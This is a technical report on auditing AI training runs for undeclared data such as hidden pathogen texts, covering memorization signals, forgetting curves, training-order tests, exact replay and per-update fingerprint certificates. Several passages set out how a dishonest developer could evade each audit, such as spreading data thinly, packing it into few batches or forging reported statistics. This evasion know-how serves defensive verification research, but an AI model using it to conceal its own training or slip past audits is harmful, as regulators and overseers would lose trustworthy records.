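To test subtraction, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data left out and compared the results with an honest run. They used 1% samples and 20 random seeds. The bound stayed low for honest segments and consistently separated them from segments missing as little as 5% of their data.

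On the grid, skipping data should make the segment's diagonal cell paler. Skipping half the documents lowers the average jump by about half, but skipping 5% lowers it by only about 5%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation between segments. The bound is more sensitive because it concentrates on the low end of the distribution, where honest examples are rare. When half the documents were skipped, the individual jumps formed two separate humps, one for documents the model had trained on and one for those it had not.

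Choi and colleagues did not replay the segments with missing data. In a related experiment, adding data to a segment led to measurably different weights, and they infer from this that replay would confirm the lie.

### Where the signal weakens

The signal was weakest in the Pythia model with 70 million weights. Its diagonal faded during training, and by the last 18 checkpoints, the jumps of trained and validation examples had nearly the same distribution. Choi and colleagues found the subtraction bound too loose to be useful for this model, but tight for GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models. In the model with 1 billion weights, the diagonal remained clear up to the last few checkpoints.

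Size may not be the only reason, because the models also differed in how many tokens they trained on per weight. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 4,300 per weight for the smallest and 300 for the largest that Choi and colleagues tested. The GPT-2 run had about 71. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well finished models predict the batches they trained on at different points. Across about 600 training runs, with models of up to 3.9 billion weights, they found that the advantage on training data shrinks as tokens per weight increase. A small model with a very large dataset is therefore a particularly hard case. Frontier models have far more weights than these but also train on far more text, so it is hard to predict from these trends how strong their signal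 would be.

Choi and colleagues also saw weaker memorization near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Bergsma and colleagues tested one schedule in which the learning rate dropped to zero several times, and the finished model predicted the batches from those moments no better than text it had never seen. A developer might therefore prefer to falsify a segment with a low learning rate.

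But hidden documents would probably also teach the model less there. In another experiment, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights on general text and placed 5 billion tokens of a code-heavy mix in one of ten positions. With each of three learning-rate schedules, the models predicted new text of that kind best when the mix came where training data left the strongest trace. If hazardous text behaves the same way, the most useful place to hide it is also one where the auditor can easily see that declared documents are missing.

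For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the bound for honest segments rose as the gap between checkpoints widened, but it was still only about 5% with checkpoints 5,000 steps, or roughly 10 billion tokens, apart. A developer could therefore store a fifth as many checkpoints. The small run has only 10,000 steps, so the same gap would leave it with two segments, the minimum for the order test. With an honest bound of 5%, an auditor also cannot use the test alone to rule out a subtraction of 5%, which is the size of the swap in segment 7. The auditor would have to recognize that a bound near 10% is unusual for that model.

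### Later evidence from larger models

The original experiments, from 2023, used models with up to 1 billion weights. Later studies have measured the same effect in larger models, though mostly for other purposes.

The closest is by Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, who wanted to know how much training on a document improves a model's prediction of it. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Here the treated group is a segment's documents and the untreated one is the validation set. Their estimate of the immediate effect is

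(change in log-probability of the segment's documents) − (change in log-probability of the validation documents)

Because loss is the negative of log-probability, this is the average memorization jump, except that Lesci and colleagues sum the loss over a sequence, while Choi and colleagues average it. Lesci and colleagues applied it to all eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, sampling about 100 sequences from each 1,000-step segment. They found some immediate memorization in every segment. It was stronger in larger models and rose and fell with the learning rate, in agreement with the earlier results.

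In their analysis, interpreting the average score at a single checkpoint as an effect of training also requires the auditor to assume that the validation and training documents come from the same distribution. The jump requires only that the losses of the two groups would have changed in parallel without training. The average jump could therefore still be valid if, for example, a developer removed duplicates from the training data but not from the validation set. The pattern over time was similar enough across model sizes that the results for the model with 410 million weights helped predict those for the largest. An auditor might therefore be able to learn what an honest run looks like from a smaller model, although nobody seems to have tried this in an audit.

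*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how models change during training, reports that initial experiments found no effect of data order on memorization, but later work with better methods found one.

That later work includes *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of whether one model derives from another. The test needs only the finished model and the order of the training data. It measures the correlation between an example's position in training and the probability the model assigns to it. The researchers tested models of about 7 billion weights from five families, with datasets of 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples clearly distinguished them from chance. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is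 about ten times what chance would typically produce.

The test also found a false training record. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights had trained on the version of its dataset without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its predictions instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, and that the probability of such a match by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. The model is popular in research on training, and nothing suggests that the error was deliberate. A test of data order can therefore expose a wrong record for a released model, at least when the tester has both candidate datasets.

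These studies confirm the effect in models with up to 12 billion weights, but the researchers did not construct false transcripts and try to detect them. Liu and Sharma did so in 2026. They compared the tests of Choi and colleagues with their own system, which logs every update during training and replays a random 1%. Their system had higher detection rates, and the memorization tests could not reliably detect added data. No one appears to have published an attempt to run the joining, interpolation and subtraction tests on a frontier model.

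### Documents that the auditor does not have

All these tests start from the loss on a particular document, so an auditor can look for excluded documents only if it has copies of them. If a regulator had the 25,000 pathogen texts, the auditor could compute their average jump at each of the ten checkpoints after W0 and look for a segment where the average is unusually high. Web pages would be a poor comparison, because a model that is learning biology from permitted sources will also get better at predicting pathogen texts. The auditor would need similar texts that were certainly not in the training data. It would also have to test the texts as a group. *Position* cites research on membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's outputs whether a given document was in its training data. On the Pythia models, such methods barely did better than guessing.

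A clean result would cover only the texts the auditor tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a model did not train on a given dataset as a task for future research, and that task assumes the auditor already knows which dataset to check. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data equal to half of a GPT-2 segment, the memorization scores of the declared documents did not change.

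## Experiments on how long a document's trace lasts

An auditor who has copies of the excluded documents can check each checkpoint for a jump in their memorization scores. Finding one depends on how large a trace the documents left and how fast later training erased it. Researchers have measured both by inserting known documents into a training run and tracking the model's loss on them.

### The forgetting curve

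Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI with about 1 billion weights. The stage has 23,852 steps and 50 billion tokens. They sorted documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, into 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty. A coin toss decided which document of each pair went into the training data. The inserted text made up 0.135% of the tokens. The institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the comparison. For each document, they computed

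gain = loss in the comparison run − loss in the altered run

and the trace of an inserted document is its gain minus the gain of its partner. Subtracting the partner's gain removes any improvement that similar documents share.

Until the model reached a document, the average trace stayed within about 0.001 of zero. It then rose sharply and began to fade.

| Steps since the model trained on the document | Share of the peak trace left |
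|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% |

The true shares are lower, because checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart and the first measurement came about 495 steps late on average. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports finer measurements from an experiment that replaced batches at nine points in a run. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then gradually rose back to the level of a model that had never trained on it. The delay probably comes from the optimizer's running averages, which carry part of each gradient into later steps.

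Based on the midpoints in the table, the trace takes about 4,400 steps to halve at first and about 8,700 later, so forgetting slows down. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found a similar slowdown for facts inserted into training data. They fitted the forgetting with a power law in the number of steps, whereas earlier work had described an exponential decline. They also found that models trained with small batches forget faster, so an auditor cannot assume that a rate measured in one run applies to another.

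### Learning rate, repetition and model size

In the OLMo experiment, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Documents inserted before step 4,000 had a peak trace of 0.084, compared with 0.022 for those inserted after step 20,000. By the end of the run, the early documents retained 21% of their peak and the late ones 82%, so both groups finished at about 0.018. The early documents' higher peaks and greater fading had nearly canceled out, so someone looking only at the finished model might conclude that the traces had not faded at all. Banaei and colleagues warn that this result depends on the learning-rate schedule.

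The trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy of a scientific paper to 0.73 for 32 copies.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied how model size and timing affect memorization. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The larger models memorized text after fewer repetitions. Models trained on the larger dataset memorized less from the same number of copies.

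Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion weights that received the inserted text during only part of training. When all the text came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it, although earlier checkpoints showed that the model had learned it and then forgotten it. When all the text came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than if the text had been spread over the whole run. The researchers recommend putting sensitive data early in training to protect privacy. A developer could hide documents the same way, and an auditor would then need the early checkpoints to detect them. The developer might also gain less from the hidden documents, because the finished model had lost the inserted facts as well as the wording. These tests did not address whether a more general skill would survive.

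### Whether forgetting stops

An earlier study, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), suggested that forgetting eventually levels off. The researchers trained models repeatedly on a dataset of about 103 million tokens, interrupting this once to train on the whole validation set a single time. They measured how often the model's most probable next token was correct. On the validation set, this share fell quickly and then settled at what they called the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher for larger models, and repeating the inserted text several times in a row raised it by around a percentage point. Spacing the repetitions out made almost no difference.

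The baseline does not show that a trace lasts forever, because it is a raw accuracy that includes tokens the model would have predicted correctly without training on the text. Larger models predict more of those tokens. Tirumala and colleagues also note that the loss on the inserted text often kept rising after the accuracy had settled.

Raw loss can also hide forgetting. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model on about 490 million tokens and found roughly the same loss on early and late training data. They then trained a smaller model on one dataset followed by another, and its loss on the first kept improving while it trained on the second, because the model was getting better at text in general. But its recall dropped clearly, and recovered little, for names that were common in the first dataset and rarer in the second.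 An auditor who plotted raw loss on suspect documents would have the same difficulty. The memorization score reduces this problem by subtracting the validation loss.

### Recovering the training order from a finished model

A trace too faint to see in one document can still show up in the average over a million documents. The correlation test by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on this. It compares rankings rather than raw values. If the model comes from the training run in question, examples seen later in training should tend to have higher probabilities.

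Their p-values are exact if the developer shuffled the data before training. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Compute the correlation for the real training order.
2. Assign the positions to the examples at random, compute the correlation again, and repeat this 999 times.
3. See where the real correlation ranks among all 1,000.

If the model has no connection to the training run, the real order is one more random order, so its correlation is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks and has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. This holds whatever the documents are about and however the model works. The test also needs no comparison set of unseen text. For rank correlations, a standard formula replaces the reshuffling, which makes it practical to calculate extremely small p-values.

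Documents differ far more in how hard they are to predict than in how well a model remembers them, so Kuditipudi and colleagues usually subtract each document's log-probability under an unrelated reference model. The choice of reference greatly affects the result. In a test of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

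The main experiment covered more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The weakest results came from Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights. Three of these had become much worse at predicting the original training text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6, up from about 3 before fine-tuning.

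The order also remained detectable after long stretches of further pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the data from the first 70,000 steps after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. For one OLMo model with 7 billion weights, they could detect the order of the first epoch after 544 billion more tokens. For a later version, they could detect it after 2.3 trillion more, though they needed four times as much text and the evidence was weaker. Text that looks forgotten in the Hubble tests may therefore still have left a trace that only a much larger sample would show.

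In an audit, the data order that Choi and colleagues derive from a hash serves as the shuffle, so an auditor could test the declared order in the same way. Excluded documents have no declared position, so the auditor has to test for them using comparison texts. The reliability of the p-value then depends on how good the comparison is.

### Why reciting a text depends less on when it appeared

EleutherAI's researchers reported in their 2023 paper introducing Pythia that a passage's position in training had little effect on whether the model memorized it. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. This result is compatible with the correlation with training order, because exact recitation is a much cruder measure.

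In the OLMo experiment, a single exposure lowered loss by an average of 0.022 per token. Over 32 tokens, a reduction of that size adds up to 0.7, which roughly doubles the probability of the whole passage. A passage with a probability of one in a billion would rise to two in a billion, and the model still would not recite it. Only passages already close to the threshold for recitation can cross it. A rank correlation includes every small shift, and averaging over many documents reduces the random differences between them but not the shift.

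In the Hubble model with 8 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after four copies, but an effect on exact recitation appeared only at 16. Passages that a model can recite have often appeared many times, and shuffling the dataset scatters the copies over the whole run, so the position of any one copy gives little information. When Wei and colleagues confined all the copies to the last quarter of training, the model could reproduce more of the text, so order can matter for recitation as well.

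### Traces in the model's activations

A document may leave a trace in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, as well as in its loss. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each person's name with a random string so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then averaged the activations for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

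A probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in loss did not seem to explain the effect.

An auditor could in principle train such a probe on declared documents, whose dates are known, and apply it to suspect ones. The experiment doesn't yet show that this would work. Each random string appeared in only one of the six sets, whereas the name of a pathogen also appears in permitted texts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that more training on a set moved it toward the recent end of the line, so the probe might confuse a document the model saw often with one it saw recently.

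### One document compared with a collection

The OLMo experiment gives the clearest measure of a single document's signal. Its reference was a nearly identical run without the inserted documents, which is better than any real auditor would have. Even so, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents the model had not trained on caught only 3.8% of those it had trained on once, or 8.8% after adjusting for the noise in each document's score. Methods that used no reference model caught at most 1.6%. At the 3.8% detection rate, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms if only 0.2% of the candidates were in the training data. Repetition raised the detection rate for scientific papers from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

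Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, got more out of single documents. They tested whether Pythia with 6.9 billion weights had trained on particular scientific papers. They split each paper into eight chunks and gave each chunk a p-value *p* by comparing it with chunks from papers outside the training data. The paper's score is the average over its chunks of

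cot(π × p)

This function is about 32 when *p* is 0.01, 0 when it is 0.5, and −3 when it is 0.9, so one strongly remembered passage can outweigh several ordinary ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected 15.6% of the papers in the training data. Averaging the chunks' evidence detected 7.4%, and using the loss alone detected 4.2%. The model was larger than the one in the OLMo experiment, and Niu and colleagues tuned their scores on papers they already knew to be in or out of the training data. Either difference could explain why the result was better than in the OLMo experiment. An auditor could also tune the scores on documents the developer has declared, but those would include no pathogen texts.

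Both studies found much stronger evidence for collections than for individual documents. When half of a collection of 100 papers came from the training data, Niu and colleagues detected a difference from unseen papers essentially every time. But when they tried to list the individual papers that came from the training data, while keeping wrong entries below 10% of the list, they found fewer than a tenth of them. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. They needed 14 with a reference run that used a different data order, and 87 with the checkpoint from before the whole stage. These results are encouraging for an audit because a regulator would mainly want to know whether the developer used the pathogen texts at all.

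These numbers depend on using comparison documents from the same field. Most of the inserted text in the OLMo experiment came from scientific papers, and the model's loss also fell by 0.042 on papers that had not been inserted, nearly twice the trace of the inserted papers. If pathogen texts were compared with general web pages, a larger sample would make a false accusation look more certain.

### Dating a suspect document

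With a series of checkpoints, the auditor can estimate when the developer used a set of documents. In the small run, the procedure would be:

1. Pair each suspect text with a similar text that was certainly not in the training data.
2. Compute both memorization scores at all eleven checkpoints and subtract the second from the first.
3. Average the differences over all pairs and find the checkpoint where the average rises most. The model probably trained on the suspect texts in the segment that ends there.
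4. Check that the difference fades at later checkpoints, as the forgetting curve predicts.

The test identifies a segment of training rather than a single step, and its reliability depends mainly on the number of documents. If the rise in the correct segment averages *r* times the normal spread between pairs, then with *n* documents the average rise is *r* × √*n* times its standard error. In the OLMo experiment, *r* at the end of training was 0.71 with the nearly identical run as reference and 0.27 with the checkpoint from before the stage. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for an auditor who compares neighboring checkpoints, so it might be higher or lower than both values. The table gives the chance that the correct segment out of ten shows the largest rise, assuming that all the documents fall in one segment and that the noise is independent and equally large in each.

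| Suspect documents | Right segment, *r* = 0.71 | Right segment, *r* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 25% | about 15% |
| 10 | about 73% | about 30% |
| 100 | over 99% | about 85% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the estimated date for a single document is nearly useless, while the estimate for a thousand documents is close to certain under these assumptions.

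A developer can obscure when it trained on the documents by spreading them across segments. If it trains on 100 of 1,000 suspect texts in each of the ten segments, the average rise at each checkpoint is a tenth as large. Even with *r* at 0.71, the rise is about 2.2 standard errors, and no segment stands out.

Timing can also help with the problem of related text. If the developer followed a hash-derived data order, permitted biology documents are spread almost evenly over the run, and the model should improve on pathogen texts gradually. Permitted data could not easily explain a sudden improvement in one segment, even if the auditor's copies differed from the texts the developer used.

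## Experiments that look for undeclared data by repeating parts of training

An auditor can look for undeclared data without having a copy of it by repeating segments of training with the declared data and checking whether the weights change in the same way. The auditor cannot tell from a mismatch what the extra documents were. But if every segment matches, the list of declared documents is complete, and the auditor only has to search that list for hazardous material.

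### Extra data in a single segment

Choi and colleagues tried this on their GPT-2 run. They added undeclared data to only the 1st, 10th or 18th segment. In one version, the extra data was web text from the same source as the declared data, equal to 50% of the segment. In the other, it was computer code from GitHub, equal to 5% of the segment, or about 25 million tokens. The second version resembles adding pathogen texts to segment 7 of the small run.

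The memorization scores of the declared documents did not change, but the distance between successive checkpoints spiked at the altered segment. Replaying that segment with only the declared data produced a checkpoint that was farther from the reported one than repeated honest runs were from each other. These results held across four random seeds.

They repeated the experiment on the Pythia model with 70 million weights, adding only 1/32 (about 3%) of a segment's data from the same source. Replay again distinguished the altered segments from honest ones. The spike was less reliable, and they note one only for a segment in the middle of training.

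To reduce computation, Choi and colleagues replay only segments that fail a memorization test, have an unusual validation loss, or move the weights much more or less than neighboring segments do, plus a few chosen at random. If the developer added data to every segment, the weights would move farther in all of them and none would stand out, but replaying any randomly chosen segment would show that the developer's claim was false.

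The researchers acknowledge that these defenses would miss a developer that adds "a modest amount of data within a small number of segments." Such an addition causes no clear spike, and a few random replays will probably cover other segments. The developer can also suppress the spike by leaving out an equal amount of declared data or by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Replay would still expose either change, because the auditor would use the declared data and learning rate, but only if the auditor chose that segment.

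### Distance, tolerance and noise

To replay segment 7 of the small run, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Load the full training state saved with W6.
2. Train on the documents declared for segment 7, in the declared order and with the declared settings. The result is the replayed W7.
3. Measure the distance between the replayed and the reported W7, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights.
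4. Divide this by the average distance that the two moved from W6, and accept the segment if the result is below a set tolerance.

As a formula:

replay error = distance(replayed W7, reported W7) ÷ ½ × [distance(W6, replayed W7) + distance(W6, reported W7)]

where the whole bracket, halved, is the divisor. Suppose both versions of W7 are 10 units from W6 and 0.1 units from each other. The replay error is then 0.01. If hidden training had moved the reported W7 to a point 10.4 units from W6 and 3 units from the replayed version, the error would be 3 ÷ 10.2, or about 0.29.

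Hardware noise usually keeps the error above zero even when the trainer has declared the data honestly, because the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

The auditor can estimate the normal error by replaying a segment several times and then set the tolerance somewhat higher. Setting it too low leads to false accusations, but raising it too far lets small additions through. In the *SciCheck* experiments, which used small networks of at most 500,000 weights, the verifier set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in its own honest segments. For an image network with noisy computations, this produced tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed although the trainer had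 carried out only 35 of its 50 steps, because its error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

A developer could exploit the noise by spreading its hidden data thinly across segments. In the small run, it could add 2,500 pathogen texts to each of the ten segments, or 0.5% of each. Every replay would then involve a falsified segment, but the difference might be too small to distinguish from the noise. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested made up about six times as large a share of its segment.

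### How far exact reproduction has come

If replay gives exactly the same bits as the original training, the auditor can set the tolerance to zero. Even one undeclared document in a replayed segment would almost certainly cause a mismatch. Suliman and colleagues found zero error when they recomputed single steps on the same type of chip, and more recent work extends this result to much larger models.

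In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) studied how a customer can check a company it has hired to fine-tune a language model. They replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. Exact matching required software that used a fixed order of operations, and the auditor needed the same type of chip, the same software and the full training state. The training was LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so these results do not show that pretraining at that size is equally repeatable.

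Pretraining is harder to reproduce because developers divide it among many chips, and changing the division changes the order in which numbers are added. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different machines also agree exactly. They made the whole pretraining run of a model with 1.6 billion weights reproducible. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware, follows one rounding convention, and calculates each random number from its position in the sequence. It also keeps the data in the same order regardless of the number of chips. An auditor with a single device can therefore repeat any step that the developer's cluster performed.

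Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, avoid the problem of summation order by computing exact sums, which are the same in any order. They apply this to training with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a chip can usually add up their products without rounding. The software checks whether any rounding occurred and recomputes the result exactly if it cannot rule this out.

| Work | What matched bit for bit | Added training time |
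|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 2,100 fine-tuning steps, on matching hardware | 13.4–49.9% for a model with 7 billion weights |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights, on AMD and NVIDIA chips and with the work divided differently | 11.8–60.5% for models with 8–14 billion weights and larger inputs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining steps of a model with 1.6 billion weights, on several makes of chip | 420–580% |

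Repeatability on one kind of hardware has less overhead, and industry already uses it. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. Deterministic training can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and the paper presents faster methods for part of the computation. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. An auditor with access to similar hardware could therefore apply a tolerance of zero to some frontier developers.

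Exact replay may also help with reinforcement learning, which the hash-derived seed cannot cover. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers made text generation repeatable in 2025 and then extended the method to reinforcement learning. An auditor could in principle regenerate both the model's outputs and the updates based on them. The paper calls exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem."

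### The chance of picking a falsified step

With exact replay, the auditor will detect any falsified step it repeats. But it has to select a falsified step to repeat, and hidden training produces few of them. Once the pathogen texts have changed the weights, the developer can carry out every later step honestly from the altered weights, and those steps will pass. Only the steps that included the hidden training will fail.

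Suppose *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* different steps at random. The first check misses with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If it does, *N* − 1 steps remain, of which *N* − *k* − 1 are honest, so the second check misses with probability (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance that all the checks miss, so

chance of detection = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

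Xia and colleagues work this out for 200 steps and ten checks.

| False steps among 200 | Chance that ten checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 40.9% |

The auditor would need 74 checks to have a 90% chance of choosing at least one of five false steps. The chance of testing a false step can be higher, because replay starts at the last checkpoint before the chosen step and also tests the steps in between. Xia and colleagues calculate that with a checkpoint every five steps, ten checks have a 55% chance of covering at least one of five skipped updates, though this requires more replay.

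The same formula applies to whole segments. With a single false segment, the chance of detection is *s*/*N*, the share of training that the auditor repeats. In the small run, replaying two of the ten segments would catch the additions in segment 7 20% of the time and take 20% as much computation as the original training. But if the developer had put some of the pathogen texts in every segment, an exact replay of any one segment would be enough to detect additions.

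A dishonest developer who spreads hidden documents across more segments therefore makes them harder to date from their memorization scores, but also increases the number of segments in which replay could detect them. Concentrating the documents in fewer segments is the better choice against an auditor who has no copies of them and must rely on replay.

The formula also assumes that the developer cannot predict the checks. Xia and colleagues have the trainer commit to its records with hashes before anyone draws the sample. *SciCheck* explains that if the verifier instead has a fixed number of checks and reveals its choices as training proceeds, the trainer can falsify everything after the last check without risk.

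Sampling is unnecessary if every step is checked. Donaghy and colleagues published their training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and they invite many independent auditors to repeat one step each. Together, the auditors could check the whole run and would then detect even a single false step. This suits an open model, but a company that keeps its data and weights secret could not recruit the public as auditors.

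### What warning signals add

Random checks are inefficient when few steps are false, so Xia and colleagues tested whether information recorded during training could help the auditor find the false ones. The trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight update for every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are, takes 80% of the steps it checks from the top 15%, and chooses the other 20% at random from the remaining steps.

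They tried this on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights. In each run, they falsified five steps, either by using four times the declared learning rate or by skipping the update. They did three runs of each kind, which gave 15 false steps per kind.

| Type of falsification | False steps in the top 15% | Chance of choosing one with ten checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
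|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 | 9 of 15 | 64% in each run | 19 |
| Skipped update | 1 of 15 | 5%, 30% and 5% | 92, 33 and 92 |
| Either, with purely random checks | – | 22.8% | 74 |

The signals helped greatly in finding the raised learning rates, but in two of the three runs with skipped updates they made the audit worse than random checking, because the auditor used most of its checks on unusual but honest steps. On a smaller model, Xia and colleagues timed complete audits with enough checks for a 90% chance of selecting a false step. Using the signals cut the time by 49% and 67% in two cases with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% in a case with skipped updates. They had to know which steps were false to choose the number of checks, so a real auditor could not count on these reductions.

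The trainer also writes the reports, so it can falsify them. When Xia and colleagues replaced the numbers for the false steps with smooth, ordinary-looking values, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%. The *SciCheck* experiments showed the same weakness when the trainer stopped training early and filled in the missing record with slightly altered statistics from its own honest steps. Statistical detectors ranked such a run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

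Replay can catch a false report if the auditor chooses the step it describes. In a test on a 100-step run, Xia and colleagues planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random and rejected the run at the eighth, where the trainer had reported an update size of zero and replay gave about 0.085. Reaching that point took 34 replayed steps and 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself.

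Neither type of falsification in the ranking tests involved undeclared documents. In a separate test on a smaller model, replay exposed a swapped batch, but that result doesn't show whether the ranking would have led the auditor to it. Pathogen texts would probably stand out more than ordinary web pages, since text that the model predicts poorly tends to produce larger updates. An auditor of pretraining can trust the distances between saved checkpoints more than reported statistics, because the auditor can compute the distances from the weights.

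### A fingerprint at every update

Liu and Sharma move most of the checking into the training run itself. In their system, Training Witnesses, a program on the developer's machines does the following at each update:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update, and of the new weights and optimizer state afterward.
2. It computes a random number from these records to decide whether to check the update. About 1% of updates are chosen, and the developer cannot tell which until the fingerprints are fixed.
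3. For a chosen update, it repeats the declared calculation from the earlier state and compares the results.
4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash, so that nobody can edit the series later.

The signed series forms a certificate, which an outsider can check without repeating the training. The certificate also contains hashes of short passages from every declared batch. A regulator with a copy of a hazardous document can use the hashes to see whether its text appears in the declared data.

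The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result, which takes much less time than saving all the weights. A forger could in theory change the weights without changing the fingerprint, but this is mathematically impossible if they change only a few weights in a row of the matrix. The program also compares one randomly chosen weight in each checked update, so it is more likely to catch a forger who changes more weights. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint check detected every attempt they report.

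The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system running, training the largest model, split across two chips, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is modest compared with that of replaying whole segments, but the developer has to install the system before training begins, because ordinary checkpoints cannot be turned into such a certificate afterward.

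### Why it matters how many updates the hidden data touched

Liu and Sharma tested the system by adding, removing and substituting training sequences. They report near-certain detection for all amounts that earlier research suggests would be enough to poison a model. They also compared the system with Choi and colleagues' method, but they treated that method as a purely statistical check and left out its replay step. The comparison therefore does not show how the two approaches would perform with the same amount of replay.

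The placement of the hidden data has a larger effect on the results. Liu and Sharma spread the altered sequences uniformly over training, so that even a small amount of data touched many updates. If the program checks each update with a probability of 1%, and *m* updates are false, then

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^m

| False updates | Chance that the program checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
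| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

A developer that spread 300 hidden documents across 300 different updates would almost certainly be caught, but it would have a 99% chance of escaping detection if it put them all in a single batch.

In the small run, mixing 25 pathogen texts into each batch of segment 7 would make 1,000 updates false, and the developer's chance of escaping detection would be about 1 in 23,000. Putting the same 25,000 texts into 50 extra batches would raise that chance to about 60%. With ten extra batches, which would hold 5,000 texts, it would be more than 90%. Batches in larger runs hold more text. Ten of the batches used for Pythia contain about 20 million tokens, which could be more than enough if a small amount of hazardous data is dangerous. The model might learn less from the texts when they are packed together, but Liu and Sharma did not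 test this.

The formula counts recorded updates, but a single recorded update could in principle conceal many others. The developer would record the weights, train on all 50 hidden batches, and then record the result as if it had come from one declared batch. The program would have only a 1% chance of checking that update. Such a large change in the weights would be suspicious, but an auditor cannot tell its size from a hashed fingerprint. An auditor who also had ordinary checkpoints could look for the change there.

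More frequent checks would help but would take more computation. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false updates, the program would have to repeat about 26% of all updates. If there were only one false update, it would have to repeat 95%.

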